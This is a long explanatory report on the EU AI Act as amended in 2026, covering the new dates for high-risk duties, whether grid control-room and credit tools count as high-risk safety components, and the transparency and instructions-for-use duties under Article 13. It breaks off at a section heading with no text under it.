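# Explainability, human oversight and data quality under the EU AI Act: designing decision-support tools for energy and other sectors

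## What the AI Act asks, of whom and from when

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a handful of practices, sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and does not regulate most other AI. For people who build decision-support tools, the high-risk duties matter most because they cover the data behind a tool, what users can understand about it, and how users can overrule it. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved their start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

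A decision-support tool is an AI system whose forecasts, alerts, scores or recommendations a person uses to make a decision. In an electricity grid's control room, such a tool might forecast the flow on each line for the next few hours, warn that one line is heading for overload, and rank the switching actions that would relieve it. The operator can then choose one of these actions or none. At a bank, a tool might turn an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a score, which a loan officer reads before granting or refusing the loan. Both tools fit the amended Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the full definition.

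A bad grid forecast can cut power to a town, while a bad credit score can deny a mortgage to someone who never sees the tool's output. The Act covers both harms under the same articles because it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Risk tiers and product safety

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level, high risk, includes credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, software that sorts CVs, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and safety components in critical infrastructure. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties. For instance, people should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and AI-generated images must be marked. All other systems pose minimal or no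 risk, and the Act barely regulates them. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter.

The Act regulates high-risk systems in the same way that EU product law regulates lifts and toys. Before selling a product, the manufacturer has to show that it meets the requirements and put a CE mark on it to tell buyers so. National authorities monitor the market afterwards. The assessment covers a system with a stated use, so the same forecasting technique can be high-risk in one product and free of duties in another.

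An AI system can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. It covers an AI system that is itself a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, if the law requires a third party to assess that product. Annex III lists uses, including critical infrastructure, hiring and credit. Whether a grid tool is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component, meaning one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

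Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them matters for transport and industry. The Act's requirements apply alongside the product law for products in Section A, but through the sector's own rules for products in Section B, which covers aviation and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a grid operator, hospital or bank. Most of the design duties fall on the provider.

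An organisation can be both provider and deployer. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a grid operator that develops its own high-risk tool has the same obligations as a vendor. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU.

A utility that puts a general forecasting product to a high-risk use takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must then give the utility enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it technical access for testing. The supplier avoids these duties if it has clearly stated beforehand that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Utilities that buy general-purpose analytics may want to check their contracts for such a statement.

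The intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A brochure can therefore widen the purpose the provider has to answer for. Much else in the Act depends on the intended purpose. The data must be representative in view of it, and the provider must test that the system performs consistently for it. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. If a vendor sells a tool for day-ahead planning and tired operators start to consult it during a disturbance, the vendor probably should have foreseen this.

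### The requirements in Articles 8 to 15

- **Article 8:** the system meets all the requirements below, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art.
- **Article 9:** the provider runs a risk management process throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10:** training, validation and testing data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
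- **Article 11:** the provider writes technical documentation before the system reaches the market, and keeps it current.
- **Article 12:** the system records events automatically in logs.
- **Article 13:** deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, with the help of clear instructions.
- **Article 14:** people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- **Article 15:** the system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and holds it.

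Articles 10 (data governance), 13 (transparency to deployers) and 14 (human oversight) are the most relevant to decision-support tools. A person who relies on a tool's advice can go wrong because the tool learned from unsuitable data, or because they misread its output or accept advice they should have rejected. Article 14 identifies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as a risk "in particular" where a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

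These articles are loosely worded. "Sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" set an aim but no measure that an engineer could test against.

### How a provider shows compliance

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure and credit, the provider does this itself, through internal control. Biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. A product under Section A of Annex I follows the assessment procedure in its own product law, with the AI requirements added. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

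Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the missing measures. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirement, to the extent that the standard covers it (the "presumption of conformity"). Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to set out what means it used instead and be ready to defend them.

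### From ethics guidelines to trustworthy by design

The Commission has framed its AI policy around "trustworthy AI" since 2018, according to Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In 2019 a Commission-appointed expert group published the non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. A voluntary questionnaire, ALTAI, followed in 2020. In 2021 the Commission proposed a binding law and introduced the risk tiers. Parliament and Council then added the chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 make those four themes from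 the guidelines binding, but only for high-risk systems.

Trustworthy by design means building these properties in from the first specification instead of checking for them at the end. The Act's wording reflects this approach. Articles 13, 14 and 15 each require that high-risk systems be "designed and developed in such a way" that they have the property the article covers. Article 9 requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, to control the risks it cannot eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It also requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which prevents a team from setting the thresholds after seeing the results.

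This is also practical, because some omissions cannot be corrected late in development. If a team finds at final inspection that its training data contain no ice storms, a better manual will not fill the gap, and no one can recover logs that the software never wrote. Before the first model is trained, such a specification for the grid tool above would set out which weather and network states the data must cover, what the operator sees next to each recommendation, and how the operator rejects one.

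### The dates as amended

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), amends the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July. The law firm Cooley reports that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Secondary accounts disagree on the adoption date (the European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May), but the act itself is dated 8 July.

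| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions; AI literacy (Article 4) |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on sexual imagery without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
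| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The new date gives their providers sixteen more months, and the deadline for AI in regulated products is now a year later than before.

In the recitals, the explanatory passages that open an EU law, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union give two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise the rules. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due by February 2026 but came out only as a draft in May.

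According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission first proposed the two dates as the latest possible start dates, and the duties could have begun earlier if standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, hoping for greater clarity and predictability. Providers can now plan around a known date, but the duties will start then even if the standards are not ready.

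**Systems already in use.** Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union explain in a recital that this test applies to the type and model. If one unit was lawfully on the market in time, the provider may keep selling identical units without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

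How this applies to a retrained model is less clear. A forecasting tool needs retraining as load patterns drift, perhaps every season. Neither Article 111 nor the recital settles whether new weights in an old architecture are a significant change of design. The nearest guide is the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But that definition is hard to apply to an older system, which never had a conformity assessment.

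**AI literacy.** Article 4 already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required them to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers made the change because of the burden on smaller firms. A company that runs a control room must still take steps to teach its operators about a new forecasting tool, but it no longer has to reach a set standard. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

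### The dispute over the delay

Industry groups wanted the postponement but thought the rest of the package did too little. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a February position paper from a technology trade association, argued that "compliance is not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities. It asked for a separate law, passed quickly, to change only the dates, so that the debate on substance would not be rushed to meet the deadline. After the deal in May, CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026), from another industry group, welcomed the delay as "the bare minimum".

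Civil society groups objected to reopening the law at all. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine organisations, argues that the delay leaves people unprotected in workplaces, health care and public services, where AI is already in use. The groups also criticise the process for relying on weak evidence and lacking a proper impact assessment. They fear that, with this precedent, companies that dislike a new digital law may use the years before it applies to try again to weaken it.

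DIGITALEUROPE's claim of impossibility goes too far. Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Act can apply without standards, because providers may show compliance in other ways. The Act does legally need member states to enforce it, and she gives their delays more weight than the lack of standards. Most Annex III providers assess their own compliance, so a careful one could have complied in August 2026, though at greater cost and with less certainty. The critics' case is also stronger than the sixteen-month delay suggests, because a credit-scoring tool that a private lender puts into service in November 2027 may stay outside the high-risk duties for as long as its design does not change.

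Raposo, writing for Verfassungsblog, doubts that the extra time will help either side. In her view, the problem is the Act's design, for example that the same standards are meant to cover health care, policing and education, and a provider who lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it when the new date arrives. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

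## When a decision-support tool counts as high-risk

Before a provider can plan for December 2027, it has to know whether its tool is high-risk. Most tools in the electricity sector are not. Annex III's entry on the supply of electricity covers only safety components, so the common claim that all AI in the energy sector is high-risk is wrong. The Commission proposes to read "safety components" narrowly, which would exclude most forecasting and planning tools. Some tools that support live decisions in a control room are high-risk, but it isn't always clear why those are included and others aren't.

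The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, which includes nine examples from electricity. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that will supervise providers, so a provider that departs from them will probably have to explain why.

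### The two routes of Article 6

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs third-party assessment under the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The European Commission gives two examples that could occur in a power station. One is an AI system that monitors gas concentrations in equipment for explosive atmospheres and can command a shutdown. The other predicts runaway pressure in pressure equipment and triggers protective measures. Software that displays load forecasts in a control room is not normally a product under any of these laws.

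The 2026 amendment narrowed this route slightly. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the condition if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. For example, a smart thermostat does not become high-risk just because its use of the radio spectrum requires such an assessment.

Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, although the Commission can amend the list. Point 2 covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in running critical digital networks and services, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Annex III also covers credit and hiring tools, whether or not they are safety components.

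Both routes depend on the intended purpose, and the provider assesses whether its tool is high-risk, under the supervision of the authorities. The European Commission warns against relying on a disclaimer. If a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses, and excluding those uses in the terms of service does not change this when the sales material promotes them.

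A decision-support tool can be high-risk even if a person always makes the final decision. The European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use falls under Annex III, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a tool into modules. If several AI components together materially influence a decision in a high-risk use, the Commission assesses them as one system.

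### What makes a component a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2026 amendment kept both tests and added that a component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers. In a recital, the European Parliament and the Council explain that the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and could have extended the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

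The function test depends on the provider's intended use, as shown in its own documents. The failure test depends on the consequences of a failure, which are assessed from the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. The European Commission notes that providers have much less control over the result of the failure test. Rewriting a manual, for example, does not change what happens on the grid when the software freezes.

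The amendment also added two paragraphs to Article 6 that pull in opposite directions:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b)** provides that, notwithstanding this exclusion, an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

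The definition and these two paragraphs apply from different dates. Article 3 is in Chapter I of the Act, which already applies, so the new definition took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 6 is in Chapter III, so its new paragraphs take effect with the high-risk duties, in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in a database of policy changes, gives only the August 2028 date, which is eight months too late for a grid tool.

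### Whether Article 6(1b) takes back the exclusion

Article 6(1b) restores to the definition nearly everything that Article 6(1a) might have removed. The European Commission gives two examples from household heating. An AI system that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, even though its purpose is efficiency, which is not a safety function. An AI system that optimises the heating schedule is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

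Only the schedule optimiser benefits from the exclusion in Article 6(1a), and it already fell outside the definition in Article 3(14) because it has no safety purpose and its failure hurts nobody. The exclusion therefore removes very little from the high-risk category. It mainly gives providers of harmless tools a clear provision to cite.

There may be one real gap, concerning damage to property. Article 3(14) covers danger to persons or property, whereas Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an optimiser's failure could burn out an unattended transformer without putting anyone at risk. The optimiser might meet the general definition but fall under the exclusion, and Article 6(1b) might not bring it back into scope. One could reply that an optimiser with that much control over a transformer is not confined to non-safety aspects, so the exclusion never applied, but the text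 does not settle the point.

For grid tools, it is harder to decide how directly a failure must lead to danger. In its chapter on products, the Commission counts false alarms, missed alarms, late outputs and gradual drift as failures. It says the danger must be more than theoretical, but that a system can create it by preventing a protective response. On that reading, a missed overload warning could well be a dangerous failure.

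The chapter on infrastructure is stricter. There, the European Commission accepts an AI system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of six safety functions:

- monitoring for and detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance, where neglecting it may directly lead to such harm
- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating the consequences of harm
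- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Nearly all of these require the system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft does not treat the failure test as a separate way to qualify, which is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b), under which a dangerous failure is enough by itself. The Commission published the draft before Parliament and Council adopted the amendment, and it still quotes the old definition.

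An overloaded power line shows why the difference matters. If a tool fails to warn that a line is heading for overload and the operator does nothing, a protection relay automatically disconnects the line when the current gets too high. This preserves the line's physical integrity, but its power now flows through neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and such a cascade can black out a region. If the only test is whether the tool protects equipment, it is not a safety component, because the relay does that job. But the relay does not settle whether the tool's failure would endanger people, since disconnecting the line can start the cascade.

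The draft helps with both questions by saying that anyone classifying a system should consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. A provider can apply this to Article 6(1b) by tracing how each failure might hurt people and noting what else would prevent the harm at each step.

### Electricity supply and critical entities

A safety component is high-risk under the electricity entry only if it also meets a condition about the activity and another about the organisation that uses it.

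The activity has to be the management and operation of electricity supply. The European Commission takes the scope from an EU list of essential services, which includes generation, transmission, distribution, supply, storage, market operation, demand response and aggregation (pooling many small producers or consumers). This entry does not cover hydrogen. It also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, because other treaties and laws govern nuclear safety, but it could cover the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

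In the Commission's reading, an AI system is high-risk under this entry only if the organisation using it is a critical entity. Each member state identifies these entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2557), based on whether it regards them as critical for essential services. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) concludes that the same system falls outside the high-risk class when an organisation without that status deploys it. For example, identical software could be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small municipal network.

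A provider has to classify its system before selling it, but this condition depends on who buys the system, and the buyer doesn't have to reveal whether it is a critical entity. The Commission says providers may choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and a critical entity can demand compliance in its tender without explaining why. A provider that hopes to sell safety components to large grid operators will therefore probably have to meet the requirements for its whole product line.

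A court may reject the Commission's added condition that a member state must have identified the company. Article 3(62) of the Act borrows the Directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets, facilities, networks and systems necessary for an essential service. Because that definition describes things rather than companies, a judge could decide that a substation is critical whoever owns it.

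### The exemption in Article 6(3)

An Annex III system can still leave the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if the provider intends it only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
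- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough for an exemption, but a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The exemption is not available for systems classed as high-risk through the product route. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

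McCann FitzGerald rightly expect the exemption to matter little for infrastructure. A grid tool needs the exemption only if it already counts as a safety component, and a system that directly protects a power grid does more than clerical work. The exemption is also unlikely to cover advice to operators. The European Commission accepts an output as preparatory only if it is a general input, such as background information. A specific recommendation, or an evaluation of the case at hand, plays a decisive role in the decision. A tool that ranks switching actions for a particular overload makes such a recommendation.

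A grid tool that reviews last year's switching decisions for consistency, for example, would qualify for the exemption but would not need it, because it would not be a safety component.

The important judgement therefore comes earlier, when the provider decides whether its tool is a safety component. The duties to document and register apply to providers that rely on Article 6(3). A provider that decides its outage-warning tool is not a safety component does not rely on Article 6(3), so it makes no entry in the database, and an authority may not learn of its reasoning until after an incident.

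### The Commission's electricity examples

The draft guidelines place two of the nine electricity examples inside the high-risk class and seven outside it.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
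| Demand forecasts for optimising the grid | No | Core safety functions are separate |
| Assistant that predicts consumption and makes recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Outage and incident warnings to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, not essential to safe operation |
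| Anomaly detection whose results feed, for example, later improvements | No | Only enriches human decision-making |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | Serves cybersecurity only |
| Image checks of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

Most of the tools energy companies usually discuss are in the "no" rows, as the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* also concludes. A utility can still have high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, which comes under the employment entry of Annex III.

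These examples are still provisional. The consultation was due to end on 23 June 2026 but stayed open until 23 July, and the Florence School expected the final guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, there was no sign that the European Commission had adopted them. The Commission's public help site for the Act, the AI Act Service Desk, still refers readers to the draft and lists the same nine electricity examples with the same reasoning. The Commission has reserved the right to update the examples after adoption.

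### Two anomaly detectors with opposite results

The table's two anomaly detectors both search for unusual patterns in data from a working grid, and a person reads the output of each. The Commission classifies the one that supports decisions on critical functions (the live detector) as high-risk, but not the one whose results are used for later improvements (the review detector).

The best explanation is that the two detectors serve different decisions. Suppose the flows on two parallel lines start to diverge in a way never seen before on the grid. The live detector flags this at once, and the operator has a few minutes to decide whether to move load or shut a line down. The review detector finds the same pattern in last month's data, and engineers adjust a setting. The operator loses the chance to act if the live detector misses the pattern, whereas a miss by the review detector delays an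 improvement. This distinction makes sense and agrees with Article 6(1b).

The European Commission does not keep to this distinction. Its text on the review detector also describes a system that finds anomalies "when operating electricity grids" so that the operator can check them. It places this system outside the high-risk class because it "exists to enrich the decision-making process", but the live detector also fits that description. The operator's check cannot distinguish the two either, since the Commission itself holds that human involvement does not affect classification.

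The outage-warning tool makes the boundary even less clear. It detects anomalies, predicts incidents and warns the control centre, whose operator can then switch loads to prevent an outage. Switching loads changes how power is distributed across the grid, and the Commission names load distribution as one of the critical functions that make the live detector high-risk. A vendor could describe the same product as either tool and get opposite classifications.

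The Commission defends its view of the outage warning by observing that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That is true of false alarms, but it does not address missed warnings. An operator who relies on the tool may assume that all is well when it gives no warning. In the chapter on products, the Commission explicitly counts false negatives as failures, so it seems odd to ignore them in a control room.

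The draft's examples from other sectors do not help much. Its high-risk examples include a system that predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water and one that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges. It excludes a patrol robot in a heating plant because the robot can only detect problems, not intervene. That reason is hard to reconcile with the sewage example, which only predicts, or with the Commission's list of six safety functions, which begins with detection.

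The draft also treats the fact that a system is not needed as a reason to exclude it in one example and to include it in another. It excludes the outage warning partly because the grid can operate safely without it, yet it includes the bridge system, which it describes as an extra that nobody needs for managing bridges, "comparable to an emergency button". The bridge example is closer to the Act, because Recital 55 describes safety components in critical infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need to function.

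The control-room tool described earlier combines a forecast, an overload warning and a ranking of switching actions. The forecast alone would not be high-risk. But the warning resembles both the live detector and the outage-warning tool, and the ranking supports a decision about load distribution while the operator is making it. The Commission assesses joint outputs as one system, so the forecast does not exempt the whole tool. If the provider sells the tool for live use by large grid operators, it would be prudent to treat it as high-risk. The provider has a good case for staying outside the high-risk class if it sells the tool only for day-ahead planning and all its documents consistently reflect that.

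A buyer can change that classification. A utility that connects a demand forecast to automatic load shedding (cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid) has probably given the forecast a safety function that its vendor did not intend. Under Article 25, the utility then becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

### Whether the test is too narrow

According to the Florence School of Regulation, stakeholders and researchers often criticise the definition of a safety component as too narrow. Their usual example is demand-side management systems, which they say would escape the high-risk duties. These systems shift or reduce consumption to suit the grid, for instance by delaying the charging of electric cars. The School's article predates the amended definition, so the criticism concerns the old wording. The new exclusions for optimisation and efficiency give critics more to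 object to, but Article 6(1b) addresses their objection for any system whose failure is dangerous.

The imbalance forecast is a stronger example for the critics than demand-side management. Grid operators have to keep generation and consumption equal at every moment, and the forecast estimates the gap there will be between them. The European Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead the operator and the market, affect grid stability and disturb the electricity supply. It still doesn't class the forecast as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and potential harm.

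Critics can also appeal to the purpose of the entry, since the Commission's own summary of Recital 55 mentions both large-scale danger to life and health and "appreciable disruptions" to social and economic activity. The test in the draft, however, focuses on physical harm that follows from damage to infrastructure and gives little weight to whether the service stays available. This distinction is odd for electricity, because losing the supply is often what harms people. For example, an outage can stop a ventilator in someone's home even if no part of the grid is damaged.

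Liability law fills only part of the gap. The Florence School points out that the EU withdrew its proposal on civil liability for AI and extended the Product Liability Directive to software instead. That directive does not cover damage that a malfunctioning AI system causes to the electricity network it was meant to improve. A claimant has to use national law, which varies by country.

The counterargument is that heavy duties should apply only to systems that pose a direct physical risk. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union take this view in the recital on the new definition, where they want the term to cover only systems that could harm people or property. There is also a good engineering argument for it, because a forecasting error can hurt someone only if traders, reserve power, operators and automatic protection all fail to stop it. If remote effects were enough,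 ordinary weather forecasts would also be high-risk, since they inform the same decisions. A small provider might also withdraw a useful forecast rather than pay for a conformity assessment, which would leave operators worse informed.

This reply is convincing for day-ahead demand forecasts and consumption estimates, where there is plenty of time to correct a mistake. It is weaker close to real time, because fewer safeguards remain between a forecast for the next 15 minutes and the grid. According to the draft, these forecasts also directly influence market participants, and if many of them act on the same wrong forecast, errors can add up instead of cancelling out.

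Both sides are partly right about demand-side management because the term covers very different systems. An app that suggests a cheaper hour for running the washing machine can fail without endangering anyone. A system that switches tens of thousands of car chargers at once controls equipment rather than advising a person, and it could cause a sudden swing in load. Demand response is on the list of essential services, so a critical entity's switching system could be high-risk under Article 6(1b) if its failure would endanger people. The final guidelines could settle most of these cases by adding that failure test to the infrastructure chapter and explaining how to treat a missed warning.

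## Transparency, explainability and the right to an explanation

Once a provider knows that its tool is high-risk, it has to make the tool transparent to the organisation that uses it. People often call this duty "explainability", but they use the same word for several different things:

- the information a provider gives a deployer so that its staff can interpret the tool's output (Article 13)
- notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system, or with content that one has produced (Article 50)
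- the explanation a deployer owes to a person affected by its decision (Article 86)
- a technical property of certain models, whose workings a person can follow.

Transparency, explainability and an explanation to the affected person can each exist without the others. A bank's chatbot can disclose that it is an AI system without explaining why the bank refused a loan. A grid operator can learn from a good manual how far to trust a neural network whose inner workings nobody can follow. A bank can use a model simple enough to print on one page and still give a rejected applicant no explanation.

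### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Researchers disagree on what transparency and explainability mean. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the Act, uses transparency as an umbrella term for interpretability and explainability. It calls a system interpretable if a person can understand it correctly and give meaning to its outputs, and explainable if people can learn why it produced an output, even when they cannot understand how. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency more narrowly, as how well people without technical training can understand a system's internal mechanisms. In *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), transparency means documenting and disclosing relevant information about a system throughout its life, which a provider could do without explaining the model's internal mechanisms.

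The most useful distinction for design is between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation. A person can directly follow the steps of an interpretable model, such as a credit scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 35 for a missed payment. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that engineers apply after training, such as Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

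The Act's list of definitions contains none of the three words, so arguments about Article 13 depend partly on which meaning the reader assumes.

### Notice that AI is in use

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. According to the European Commission, deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or deepfakes, or to AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. The notice must come no later than the first interaction or exposure. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* are final, unlike its draft on high-risk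 classification.

Article 50 matters little for most decision-support tools. A utility's chatbot for reporting outages has to disclose that it is an AI system, but a load forecast on a control-room screen probably falls outside the article. This disclosure also does not include reasons for any decision.

Another notice, which tells individuals about AI use, matters more to a refused loan applicant, who may not otherwise know there is anything to ask about. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, lists giving this notice among the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The duty starts at the same time as the other high-risk duties.

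### What the instructions for use must contain

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that the deployer can understand. The table lists the minimum contents of these instructions, taken from the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text. The examples are invented and apply to the control-room tool that forecasts line flows, warns of overloads and ranks switching actions.

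| Item | Required information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | The vendor's name and address |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Live advice to operators of a transmission grid |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Average error one hour and six hours ahead; larger errors in ice storms |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse | Operators who take silence as proof that all is well |
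| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | A panel showing which measurements led to a warning |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups | Rarely relevant to line flows, but important for a credit score |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, input specifications or other relevant information about the data sets | Readings every minute; five years of training data from one region |
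| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting and using the output | "92%" means predicted load as a share of the line's limit |
| (c) | Changes the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment | Retraining every spring and autumn |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | How to reject a recommendation |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Server requirements; monthly sensor checks |
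| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | How to export the record of a past warning |

Item (c) is useful for forecasting tools. A provider that plans seasonal retraining from the start and describes it in the instructions is less likely to need a new conformity assessment after each retraining, because a planned change is not a substantial modification.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* objects that the Act doesn't explicitly require transparency about fairness. This is only partly right, because the information listed in item (b)(v) can show, for example, that a credit score is less accurate for young applicants. But the provider has to include such figures only "when appropriate", and nothing in the list requires the provider to describe how it tried to make the system fair.

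### How much transparency is enough

Article 13(1) sets the general standard that a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and to use it appropriately, which are separate abilities. Suppose the control-room screen shows "Line 14: 92%", meaning that the predicted load is 92% of the line's limit. An operator could misread this as a 92% chance of overload. To interpret the number, the operator has to know what it measures, what time it applies to, and how far off it tends to be.

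To use the number appropriately, the operator also has to know when to disregard it, for instance when a neighbouring line is out of service in a way the training data never covered. The operator does not need to understand the model's calculations to do any of this.

Under Article 13(1), the type and degree of transparency must also be appropriate for the provider and deployer to meet their obligations, such as the deployer's duty to provide competent human oversight. The right degree of transparency therefore depends on the task. An operator with three minutes to choose a switching action probably needs more help on the screen than a planner who reads a forecast the day before.

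Article 13 does not name any explanation method or prohibit any type of model. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well they could support compliance. It observes that legal requirements usually cover what an explanation must contain and how clear it must be, but not the procedure for producing it. A provider may therefore use an opaque model, but even an accurate system does not comply if its output is not understandable enough to use.

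### Whether Article 13 requires explainable models

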